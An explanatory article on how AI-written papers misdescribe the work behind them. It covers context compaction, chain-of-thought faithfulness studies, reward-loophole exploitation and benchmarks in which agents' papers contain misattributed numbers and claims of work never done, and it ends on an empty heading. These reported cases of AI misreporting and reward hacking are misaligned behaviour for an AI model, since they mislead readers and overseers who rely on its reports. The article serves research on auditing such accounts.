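# AI-written accounts of how AI discoveries were made, and how to check them

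## What is an account of a discovery, and why can it be wrong when the result is right?

Scientists publish a result with an account of how they reached it: what question they began with, what they did and how many times, who did which part, and whose earlier work they used. Readers rely on the account to judge the result, repeat it and give credit for it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce results in mathematics, computer science and biology, and the same system often writes the account. The result can be right even when the account is wrong. A theorem can be true although the account of its discovery is false, and a table of correct experimental results can still mislead if the text around it leaves out most of the experiments.

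These systems run on language models, which are programs that learn to continue text from very large amounts of it. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running code and using tools. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it the tools, instructions and memory it needs to do this, and sometimes starts more copies of it as sub-agents.

### From a prompt to a paper

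In an invented run, a researcher asks an AI agent to find out whether an image classifier learns better when it sees its training pictures in a particular order, and to write a paper about it. The harness passes this prompt to the model with a list of tools. The model writes out some reasoning, its chain of thought, and then a command to run a short training script. The harness executes the command and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. The first script crashes. The second works, and putting easy pictures first makes no difference on either of two picture sets. The agent then tries three more orders on both sets. In one of the eight comparisons, putting hard pictures first on the smaller set comes out 1.2 percentage points ahead.

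By now the run is too long for the context window, the text a model can see as it writes. The harness therefore uses compaction, replacing the early part of the run with a half-page summary that mentions only the winning order. The model writes its paper from this summary. The paper opens with the hypothesis that hard pictures should come first and reports one test of it, on the smaller set. Every number in the paper is real, but the hypothesis came after the test and the paper leaves out seven comparisons.

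A reader could still discover this from the transcript and the artifacts. The transcript, also called the log, records the prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results in order. The artifacts are the files that the run left behind. An account is faithful if it matches what the agent did and what caused the result. The invented paper fails through selective reporting, because it reports the successful attempt but omits the number of others. An account can also contain a fabrication, which is a number or step that no run produced, or a misattribution, which is a real number reported as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run.

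Real systems work in much the same way. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which proposes ideas in machine learning, tests them and writes the papers. In its more open-ended version, the experiments form a tree. Each node holds one version of the experiment, with its code, error messages, measurements and plots. At the end of each of four stages, a language model picks the most promising node as the starting point for the next stage. After each experiment, the harness prompts the model to take notes in the style of a laboratory journal. The model later writes the manuscript section by section from the notes and plots, so any gap in the notes is likely to become a gap in the paper.

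### Four kinds of statement

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, then its next major model, had solved ten open problems. The announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, contains all four kinds of statement that people make about how an AI result came about.

One kind of account is the method narrative, which is written after the work and describes the steps that led to the result. A paper's methods section is a method narrative, whether a model or a human writes it. OpenAI released "a model's narration of its thinking process" with each solution. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that a model reconstructed this narration from reasoning traces that OpenAI did not publish.

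A contribution statement lists which person or AI system did which part of the work. According to OpenAI, for example, the system generated the mathematical arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the help of the same model, and the company takes responsibility for their correctness. Human authors normally sign such statements, though they need not have drafted them. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, a paper from July 2026, has an unusually detailed statement. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced the analyses, the code and much of the text. The human author approved each irreversible step, such as launching an experiment, and judged all the coded positive cases. A separate instance of the model audited the analysis and refuted its central claim before the final experiment. To find out whether the model also drafted the statement, readers would have to check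 the project's repository history, where, according to the paper, they can verify who wrote what.

An autonomy claim says that an AI system did the work with little or no human steering. Steering includes choosing the problem, prompting, correcting and selecting among outputs. Developers make most autonomy claims and have an obvious interest in making them. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, OpenAI called the result "notable for how it was found" because the proof came from a general-purpose model.

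A claim that an AI worked without human help can be literally true and still need checking. Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as planned. They write that the whole workflow ran "without any human modification", but also that people selected the most promising outputs at each stage, partly by checking whether the code did what the idea required. They argue that the same papers would have appeared without this selection, only among others and at greater cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that the system produced the text, but one in three is not the system's own success rate, because people had picked the three.

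The last kind is the claim of novelty, that nobody had the result or its main idea before. Developers and human authors make this claim, and so does a model whenever it writes the "related work" section of a paper. OpenAI claimed that the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Mathematicians soon disputed this. Some biologists similarly objected when Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had discovered an undescribed repeating DNA pattern around a known enzyme. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition covered that dispute in *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026).

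### What a proof needs and what an experiment needs

One of OpenAI's ten results improves the best known upper bound on how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that the proof hinges on an argument Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. A second result, on the existence of non-sofic groups, combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. OpenAI reworded its announcement. The complaints concerned credit and the claim that there had been a decade without progress, not the correctness of the theorems.

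They could hardly do otherwise, because OpenAI had also released a version of each argument in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs mathematicians have rewritten as code (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, its creator, de Moura (2026), stresses that the trusted core is small and that other people can export a proof and check it independently. Lean checks only the statement and the proof, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether the model succeeded on the first attempt or the thousandth, or on whose idea it was.

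An account can be wrong even when Lean has checked the proof. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) separates the claim an author makes, the artefact a tool checks and the verdict the tool returns. Lean checks the step from artefact to verdict, but not whether the formal statement matches the author's. The paper cites work by Bastounis and colleagues on a published Lean formalisation in which an estimate used m+5 derivatives where the original had m+4. In another case, Lean's convention that the infimum of the empty set is 0 made an undefined object look defined. A formal proof may also establish the right statement by a different argument, which leaves the author's derivation unchecked. Bastounis and colleagues proved that no algorithm can detect every unfaithful translation. So "a computer has checked this paper" is itself an account of method that can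 be wrong, and a person still has to compare the formal statement with the author's.

Experiments are far more exposed. Go back to the picture classifier, and suppose that order makes no difference at all. Suppose too that a single comparison has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. If the agent makes one comparison, the risk of a false success is 5%. If it makes eight independent ones, the risk that at least one succeeds by luck is

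1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34,

or about one in three. The 1.2 points are the same number in both cases, but they are worth much less in the second, and the reader cannot tell which case applies unless the account gives the count. The AI Scientist reruns experiments with different random seeds, which is good protection against one lucky run. It does not tell a reader how many variants and datasets the search went through first.

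The account of an experiment must also describe the code that actually ran. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, warn that AI research systems can report improved results without establishing that the method they tested is the one they describe. If the two differ, the improvement may be real while the system's conclusion about what caused it is unsupported.

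Some developers therefore require agents to write the description first. The research agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) must write a short paper on each method, covering its motivation, data and training set-up, before they train anything. The system then freezes this text and reuses it word for word after the results are in, and a monitoring model reads both the description and the code. The agent in the invented run could not have produced its hypothesis in time to meet that rule.

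In mathematics, the number of failed attempts does not affect whether a theorem is true, but it does matter for claims about the model's ability, which are empirical. OpenAI wrote that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in computing at list prices. Scientific American took this as the total for all ten problems, while Willison took it as an upper limit for each. He added that there was no word on how many problems had used the same amount without being solved.

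### The human precedent

Philosophers knew long before AI made discoveries that a published argument is a poor record of how its author came to it. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) contrasted "the thinker's way of finding this theorem" with the way he presents it to the public. He called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. He argued that actual thinking is vague and skips steps, so anyone who wants to assess knowledge should work on a "rational reconstruction" of it, a logical substitute for the real process. The reconstruction does not have to match how the thinker really thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the usual later version of the distinction separates conceiving an idea from validating it.

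*On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht, 2018) shows that Reichenbach tied the reconstruction to the real thinking through a "postulate of correspondence". The reconstruction may supply missing steps and drop detours, such as most of Einstein's seven years on the way to general relativity, but it must keep the logical errors. By that standard, the invented paper may leave out the script that crashed but must report the seven comparisons, since they bear on whether the conclusion follows.

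They also show where discovery can't be cleanly separated from justification, because the number of comparisons is part of both the history of the finding and the evidence for it. Some critics after Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, rejected the distinction entirely because it sets the history aside. Setting the history aside is harmless for a Lean proof, but for an experiment it depends on which part of the history is left out.

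In a BBC radio talk titled *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar (1964) answered yes. The talk was probably first broadcast in 1963, since the BBC's *Programme Index* (1964) lists the airing of 4 January 1964 as a second broadcast. He meant that papers misrepresent the thinking that led to the work, not that they misstate facts. In his view, the standard paper presents results as if the scientist had gathered them without any expectations, and leaves their interpretation to the discussion section. Medawar blamed this on the belief that science proceeds by induction, from unbiased observation to general law. He argued that no observation is unbiased, because scientists start with an expectation, often a guess, that determines which experiments they do and which observations they count as relevant. He wanted them to put the discussion first and admit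 to the guess.

Medawar said the methods section of a scientific paper "is OK". The fraud he described was in how scientists presented their thinking, and their reports of what they did were broadly honest, so his argument doesn't excuse an account that misreports what was done. His scientists hid a hypothesis they had, whereas the agent in the invented example made up one it never had. Medawar's remedy of stating the hypothesis first would not fix the agent's paper, which already opens with it.

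### What is new when a model is the author

One reason to hold AI systems to a higher standard than human authors, who have always tidied up the history of their discoveries, is the volume of AI work. In October 2026 OpenAI put more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts into one repository. Eigner and colleagues judge that this is more than human referees can read in any reasonable time. Readers who cannot go through the work itself will rely more on the account of how it was done.

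The second difference helps the reader. As Aufrecht notes, a philosopher has no direct access to a scientist's thinking and has at best the scientist's own spoken or written report. An agent's run leaves a transcript with the commands, their outputs and usually a chain of thought, which an outsider can compare with the account. This is better evidence than historians of science have had, provided that the developer releases the transcript. For the ten results of August, outsiders received the model's narration but neither the reasoning traces nor, to Willison's regret, the prompts.

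The third concerns memory. A scientist explaining why she dropped a dataset may be self-serving or mistaken, but she was there when it happened. The model that writes up a run may not have taken part in it. In the open-ended version of The AI Scientist, Claude Sonnet 4 writes the experimental code by default, while a different model, such as OpenAI's o1, writes the manuscript. The manuscript model has to rely on the notes to explain why the coding model dropped a dataset. If the notes don't give the reason, it can still produce a fluent explanation, and the wording may not show that the explanation is a guess.

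## What does a model know about its own work when it writes it up?

A language model has no memory of a run beyond the text in its context window. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change while it works. A model that ran the experiments an hour before writing the paper can draw on that work only if some record of it is in the context window or in a file the model opens.

### What is in front of the model

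In a short run, the model writes with a nearly complete trace of its work in the context window, including the prompt, the commands, their outputs and usually the reasoning. Longer runs go through compaction, which *Slipstream* (2026) describes as routine. Agent systems trigger it well before the window is full, because models get worse at using a context as it grows. Bigger windows only postpone it. Several current Claude models accept a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compacts in the same way at that size.

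Claude Code replaces the conversation with a structured summary and then re-reads up to five of the most recently changed files. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the model gets only its location. A user can also tell Claude Code what the summary should focus on, and may unintentionally determine what the methods section can report. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers who build their own agents can keep the last few turns word for word or write their own summary prompt. The default instruction in May 2026 was to include anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." That is sensible for finishing the task, but it doesn't specifically cover how many things the agent tried.

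OpenAI's version is harder to inspect because its interface returns the compacted history as an encrypted item, which OpenAI calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". An outsider with every visible message from a run would still not know which information from the early part was in the model's context after compaction.

Notes and saved files are a better safeguard, since compaction doesn't alter them. Inspect, an evaluation harness from the UK government's AI Security Institute, can warn a model to save what it needs before a compaction. But the files only help if the model opens them again. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a pipeline of six agents attempt four machine-learning papers. A conference for AI-authored work accepted one of them. Although all the files for an idea were in one folder, the agent writing the paper neglected the earliest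 idea and hypothesis files and relied on recent ones, and the draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation. The agents that evaluated results relied on reports by other agents and ignored problems that the raw logs would have shown. Trehan and Chopra used models from 2025 and didn't count these failures, so their observations show that the failures happen but give little evidence of how often they happen now.

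A model that delegates work to sub-agents learns about that work second-hand. In Claude's agent software, a sub-agent normally starts with an empty conversation and a prompt from the main agent, and only its final message returns. The main agent may then shorten that message in its own answer. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide describes a similar system, where each sub-agent keeps its own context and a root agent writes the final response from their reports. In both systems, sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, so a day of failed commands can reach the model writing the paper as one sentence that has already been summarised twice.

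### What may be missing

The reasoning text is the part of the record most easily lost. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, then covering GPT-5.5, described conversations in which prompts and outputs carry over from turn to turn but reasoning doesn't. A turn starts with a user message and may contain many tool calls, and OpenAI advised developers to preserve the reasoning within it. So an agent could keep its reasoning through hours of work, then lose it when the researcher asked it to write the paper. By November OpenAI had a setting that gives some models the available reasoning from earlier turns, and *Using GPT-6* lists persisted reasoning among that family's features.

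Claude models can also build on earlier reasoning if the developer's code sends it back, but according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, some models cannot read the reasoning of others. If a harness switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, Opus answers without Fable's reasoning and no error appears, though the response does list what the system dropped. This switch can happen without anyone choosing it, such as when one model refuses a request and another takes over. Anthropic also lets developers set rules for clearing old tool results, which removes measurements as well as reasons. Losing the reasons is more serious for a method narrative because they are often recorded nowhere else. For example, a command shows which learning rate the agent used but not why the agent chose it.

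The model writing the account usually doesn't have abandoned runs in its context. Trehan and Chopra gave each idea its own workspace, and three of the four ideas failed, so the agent that wrote up the fourth had no files from the others. Similarly, when a researcher runs an agent ten times and keeps the best result, the copy that produced it has no record of the other nine runs unless somebody provides one.

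A model has the least information about what people did to the harness. Its context contains its current instructions, but not the earlier drafts or the failure that made someone rewrite them. Trehan and Chopra didn't systematically record their changes to the pipeline, and they concede that this makes it hard to tell which changes led to their one success. It would be harder still for a model with no record of the changes. Corrections made during a run are easier to recover, because the model receives them as text. GPT-6 accepts new instructions while it is working, and these enter its context, though the next compaction may shorten or drop them.

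### Forty settings and two compactions

Suppose an agent is training an image classifier on a small dataset and has to choose the strength of a penalty that discourages the classifier from memorising its training pictures. It tries 40 settings and picks the one with the best score. Its history outgrows its context window twice before it finishes the paper.

| Step | What happens | What the model then has about the choice |
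|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent tests 40 settings and picks number 27 because it scored highest | All 40 scores and the reason |
| 2 | First compaction | "Decision: setting 27 (best score)" |
| 3 | The agent trains a baseline and draws the plots | The same line |
| 4 | Second compaction, working from the first summary and the newer history | "Decision: setting 27, a light penalty that suits small datasets" |
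| 5 | The model writes the paper | "We chose the setting on theoretical grounds" |

The summary at step 2 omits the number 40 but is otherwise true. At step 4, the model writing the summary introduces the false reason by turning a remark about a score into one about theory. At step 5, the model reports what is in its context almost exactly. A reviewer who compared the paper with the final context would find nothing wrong, and would have to go back to the transcript from before the first compaction to see the errors. The 40 scores may still be in a file on disk, but if the agent has changed five other files since, Claude Code won't reopen that file automatically.

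The missing number is worth having. Suppose that all 40 settings are equally good and that scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. For 40 independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning setting will look about

2.16 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 points

better than it is. A reader who believes that the agent chose the setting in advance has no reason to subtract this.

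The example is invented, but what happens in step 4 is common. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 include a request for decisions or next steps. A model answering such a prompt has to interpret the run as well as record it. They also examined 667 summaries that an agent system called OpenClaw produced on AppWorld, a set of test tasks in simulated apps. They checked whether each of the 26,881 entries had a source in the tool outputs or in the previous summary. The source was missing for 3.4% of entries that copied exact identifiers, 21.0% of entries under "Decisions", and 67.7% of open to-do items. Once the summary has replaced the history, the agent can't tell which entries had a source.

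An entry without a source isn't necessarily false, because a decision the agent really made in its reasoning has no tool output behind it. The automated judge was also strict, and Min and Chen call their shares upper bounds. But an invention that gets into one summary counts as sourced in the next, so the theory about small datasets would pass any later check. Min and Chen's remedy, deleting unsourced entries at every compaction, would catch the theory at step 4 if the judge recognised it, but the model would then have to write a methods section without a recorded reason.

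The unsourced entries led to failures in their tests. Of the 35 failed runs they could analyse, 29 failed on an action that carried out a particular summary entry, and no tool output supported 22 of those entries. The tasks were errands in simulated apps, not research, but there is no obvious reason why a model would be more suspicious of such entries when writing prose than when sending messages.

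Even information that survives compaction seems to influence an agent less than the original text would. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at the same point in a task, gave them different versions of the history, and measured how far each version moved their next choices from those they made with the full history. The choices moved by 0.289 when the recent events were left out, 0.233 when they were summarised, and 0.149 when they were kept word for word. Summarising the events therefore achieved only about 40% of the reduction that keeping the original text did. The harm was greatest in the longest tasks. The agent could have looked up most of the missing facts again, as a model writing a paper could reopen its files.

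### Three causes of the same false sentence

"We chose the setting on theoretical grounds" could come about in other ways. In the table, the model has no access to the facts because an earlier summary replaced them. If the second summary in step 4 said only "Decision: setting 27", the model would have no record of why the setting was chosen, but methods sections usually give a reason. A language model learns from millions of papers what normally follows "we chose", and a theoretical reason is very likely. This gap-filling requires no intention to mislead.

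Suppose instead that there was no compaction, all 40 scores are in the window, and the model still writes the sentence. Missing facts can't explain that, but training might. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's preferences. If papers that present a principled hypothesis score better than papers that report a search, training will favour the principled story whether or not it is true. Trehan and Chopra suspect that RLHF had a similar effect on their agents, which declared success despite obvious failures and described limited results as "seminal contributions". They think RLHF rewards agreeable and optimistic answers. They didn't test this explanation, and published papers also contain many claims to be first, so imitation could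 account for much of the behaviour.

Training may also fail to discourage false accounts even when it doesn't reward them. *RECAP* (2026) points out that when developers train agents to summarize their own histories, the reward depends on whether the whole task succeeds and supervises the summaries only indirectly. An agent therefore loses no reward for a summary that gives the wrong reason for the right setting.

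Each cause has a different remedy, so it helps to know which one is responsible. A simple test for missing access is to give the same model the full transcript and ask it to write the methods section again. If the false reason goes away, the model lacked the facts, but if it stays, better notes won't help.

To test for gap-filling, one could take several runs in which the agent chose its setting for different reasons (best score, lower cost, a colleague's advice), remove the reason from each history, and compare the model's write-ups. If the same textbook motivation appeared in all of them, that would show that it came from the model's general knowledge of papers. Allowing the model to answer "the record gives no reason" would also help. If it then gives that answer, it probably supplied a reason before because the task seemed to require one.

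Rewarding a model for convincing reports should produce mostly errors that flatter the work, whereas guesses about missing facts should sometimes make it look worse, for instance by inventing a limitation. The clearest evidence would come from comparing accounts written from the same complete transcript by versions of one model from before and after reinforcement learning. Usually only developers can make this comparison. Measurements of a model's internal activity may also help.

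These causes will often work together. Compaction removes the original reason, the model draws a new one from its knowledge of papers, and training makes it less likely to write "unknown".

### Whether stated reasons match the real ones

Restoring the transcript shows what the agent did, but not fully why, since a model's stated reason may differ from what produced its answer even when the model has all the relevant information. Researchers have tested this mostly on multiple-choice questions, where they can add something to influence the answer and see whether the model mentions it.

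Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)", or added a remark that the user thought a certain answer was right. The models often followed the cue, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. In their step-by-step explanations, the models almost never mentioned the cue and instead defended the wrong answer on its supposed merits.

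Those models reasoned in text only when a prompt asked them to. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a user's opinion or a visual pattern in the examples. Others would embarrass an honest test-taker, such as an answer hidden in the code of the grader. The relevant cases are those in which the model changed to the hinted answer once the hint was there, and the measure is

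disclosure rate = (changed answers whose reasoning admits using the hint) ÷ (all answers changed to match the hint),

with a correction for answers that would have changed by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, and in many of the individual settings the rate was below 20%. Reinforcement learning for correct answers raised disclosure at first and then stopped helping. In a separate experiment the team trained models in environments with a planted loophole that earned reward without solving the task. The models learned to exploit it almost every time and rarely mentioned it in their reasoning, although nobody had trained them against a monitor, which might have taught them to hide it.

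A model can use information in its context window, leave it out of its reasoning, and give another reason for its answer. The agent with all 40 scores in its window could do the same. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites reasoning models that went further, writing that they saw no hint in the question even though their answers followed it.

The rates depend heavily on the set-up. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts an earlier replication in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the replication used only hints about the user's preferred answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) states this dependence in its title. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines another gap, between the thinking text and the final answer, in models with published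 weights. For papers, that gap may be the more important one, because readers usually get only the final text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 are nearly two years old, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2.

Such failures also occur without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger than another, and then whether the second was larger than the first. Some models answered "yes" both times and gave a plausible argument each time, so at least one of the arguments did not determine the answer.

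### The comparison with people

People also misreport the causes of their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments that showed this. In the best-known one, shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. In other experiments, outsiders who only heard about the situation gave much the same explanations as the people in it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their behaviour from common ideas about what would cause it, rather than observing them, and are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

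That is close to gap-filling. A plausible reason in a methods section will often be true, so a reader who checks a few and finds them correct learns little about the cases where the real cause was unusual.

The comparison with the shoppers is limited in three ways. The shoppers knew what they had picked up and in what order, and were wrong only about why, whereas a model that writes from a second summary may be wrong about both what it did and why. Experimenters can put the same question to the same model a thousand times, with and without the hint, while a shopper who has seen the stockings can't come to them fresh again. The shoppers also explained their choices afterwards, but a model writes its chain of thought before its answer and reads it as it goes on, so the chain of thought can be part of the cause of the answer.

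Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues, whose work *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises, inserted mistakes into the reasoning or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning has been corrupted, it wasn't relying on that reasoning. Models varied widely in how much they relied on their reasoning, and larger models seemed to rely on it less.

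### Tasks that need the reasoning

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, makes a good case for chain-of-thought text despite the hint experiments. A model can notice that a user prefers answer (C) just by reading the prompt, so the text that follows can be about something else. But if the model can't do a task without writing out intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in the text. METR's researchers repeated the hint experiments with clues so complicated that a model had to work them out in writing, and the reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used them.

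*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* also reports that answers depend more on the written reasoning when a problem needs more computation and when developers have trained the model specifically to reason. After testing whether GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors of its reasoning, OpenAI likewise suggested that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Chen and colleagues, however, found that models disclosed their use of hints less often on the harder of two question sets. But the hints were just as easy to use on the harder questions, so this result doesn't contradict the reply.

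How well the written reasoning shows what a model did depends on how hard the step was. In a research run, the model probably worked through a long derivation or the diagnosis of an obscure bug in the text, so the reasoning there is good evidence of how it reached its answer. But it can choose the highest of 40 scores, decide that a result looks good enough to stop, or leave out a dataset that spoils the pattern without working through the choice in the text. These are the choices that most affect whether an empirical result can be believed.

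The reply also applies only to the reasoning that the model wrote during the work. The model writes a method narrative later and may not draw on any of that reasoning. In the example, the agent may have truthfully written at step 1 that it picked setting 27 for its score, but by step 5 it could no longer read what it had written.

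## How often do AI-written papers misdescribe the work behind them?

To measure how often accounts go wrong, researchers must compare papers with the files from the runs behind them, but published papers rarely include those files. The best figures therefore come from benchmarks, in which researchers give several agents the same tasks and keep everything the agents produce. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems, producing 135 papers with their code and logs.

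### 135 papers and their files

Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, supplied the problems. Each took papers of their own and proposed follow-ups that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. One task was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a list of conditions the follow-up had to meet. They had internet access and no time limit, and the harness restarted them up to five times so they could improve their work. The instructions also included rules of conduct, one of which was that every number in their paper must trace to an entry in the logs.

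An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then read each paper alongside its files and answered a long list of questions. The questions formed three gates, which tested whether the paper was honest about the work, whether the submission was complete, and whether it met the scientist's standard. A paper passed a gate only if it satisfied every question in it. The judge graded each paper four times, and an answer counted as a pass if at least three of the four gradings agreed on it.

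No paper passed all three gates. Only 21 of the 135, or 16%, passed the integrity gate, and they all came from three agents.

| Agent | Papers passing the integrity gate (of 15) | Integrity criteria passed | Papers with numbers that contradict the files | Papers claiming work not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 | 2 |
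| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 | 12 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 | 11 |

The all-or-nothing rule exaggerates the differences between agents. A paper faced about 17.6 integrity criteria on average. If an agent passed each one independently with the same probability, the chance of a clean paper would be

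0.978^17.6 ≈ 0.68 for GPT-6 Astra, and 0.665^17.6 ≈ 0.0008 for Claude Fable 5.

So an agent can satisfy two thirds of the criteria and still almost never write a paper that passes. The papers behind the zeros in the table can be partly accurate, but they have more than an isolated error, because no paper from any of the six agents satisfied even 90% of the criteria.

Of the 114 papers that failed, 90 described something other than what the code did, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the files, and 68 reported work that the agent hadn't done. Many papers had more than one of these problems. Only two presented a number typed into the code as if the code had computed it.

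Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined all 540 of the judge's gradings to see how the papers failed. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data, but the logs show 320. Another claimed ten repetitions with different random seeds when the agent had run nine, and a third described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied. Papers failed criteria on whether paper and code matched 52% of the time, and criteria on tracing numbers 38% of the time. The judge faulted selective reporting in only 5% of the relevant criteria, though undisclosed selection among runs is harder to spot because it need not contradict any file.

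An agent can falsely claim to have completed work because its check was faulty, without any intention to deceive. Lee and colleagues read the transcripts of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had been too easily satisfied with its own checking. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the script that launched the experiments included only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a program to check for missing runs, but took the list of expected runs from that script instead of the plan. The program therefore reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four of the planned experiments had never run. The agent relied on this report in later reviews.

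In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote the shortfall down instead of fixing it. The research is disappointing, but the shortfall shouldn't count against the account, because the agent reported it honestly.

If compaction caused most of the errors, longer runs should produce less accurate papers, since more of their history is lost. Longer runs did have lower integrity scores overall, but this was because the slowest agents were also among the weakest. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared runs by the same agent and allowed for task difficulty, the relationship disappeared. Lee and colleagues also found no relationship with the number of steps within agents. Neither measure is a count of compactions, and all the models had context windows of a million tokens, so compaction could still matter. But it probably doesn't explain why some agents do so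 much worse than others.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested whether failures like these are fabrication, as commentary tends to call them. They drew 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for the source of each in the agent's files. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 came from the result named in the paper, 47 were in the files but belonged only to something else, such as a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source.

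The sample deliberately over-represented numbers that the team's automatic checker could trace, so the unweighted shares make the agents look better than they were. After weighting, roughly a quarter to a third of the numbers appear to have lacked proper support. Of those unsupported numbers, 81% still appeared elsewhere in the agent's files.

One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new quantum method, but that was the baseline's score. Another gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed model, but the matching recorded value was a standard deviation from a different experiment. A third presented the result for a single random seed as the average over three seeds.

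A misattributed number can be as harmful to a reader as an invented one. If a paper credits the new method with the baseline's score, its conclusion may be backwards. But the two errors need different remedies. A fabricated number has no experiment behind it, so somebody has to run one, and it is reasonable to ask what else the agent made up. When a number is misattributed, the right value is usually in a nearby file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend result files with descriptive labels, and papers that take their numbers from those files automatically so that the model doesn't retype them. Searching for numbers that appear nowhere in the files, the obvious test for fabrication, would miss nearly all misattributions.

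The four-in-five figure is less reliable than it looks, however, because these runs produce so many numbers that almost any number will appear somewhere in the files. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually look like a misattributed one. In one labelled case, the paper reported that a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, and the match was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence. The baseline's fidelity is much better evidence of a mix-up, because the match is close in meaning as well as in value. The team says that few matches were with unrelated lines, but doesn't give a count.

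The finding also covers only numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, so the sample excluded the 400 passes and the ten seeds. It also excluded sentences about experiments that never took place, which are fabrications too. The judge found false claims of completed work in half of the 135 papers. Misattribution may well be the main problem with the numbers in these papers but not with the papers as a whole.

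The labels seem fairly reliable. Two members of the team independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94% of them, after one had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When the same person relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the first answers, a quarter of the labels changed, always towards "wrong source", so if anything the team was slightly too generous to the agents.

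### The same papers with a different judge

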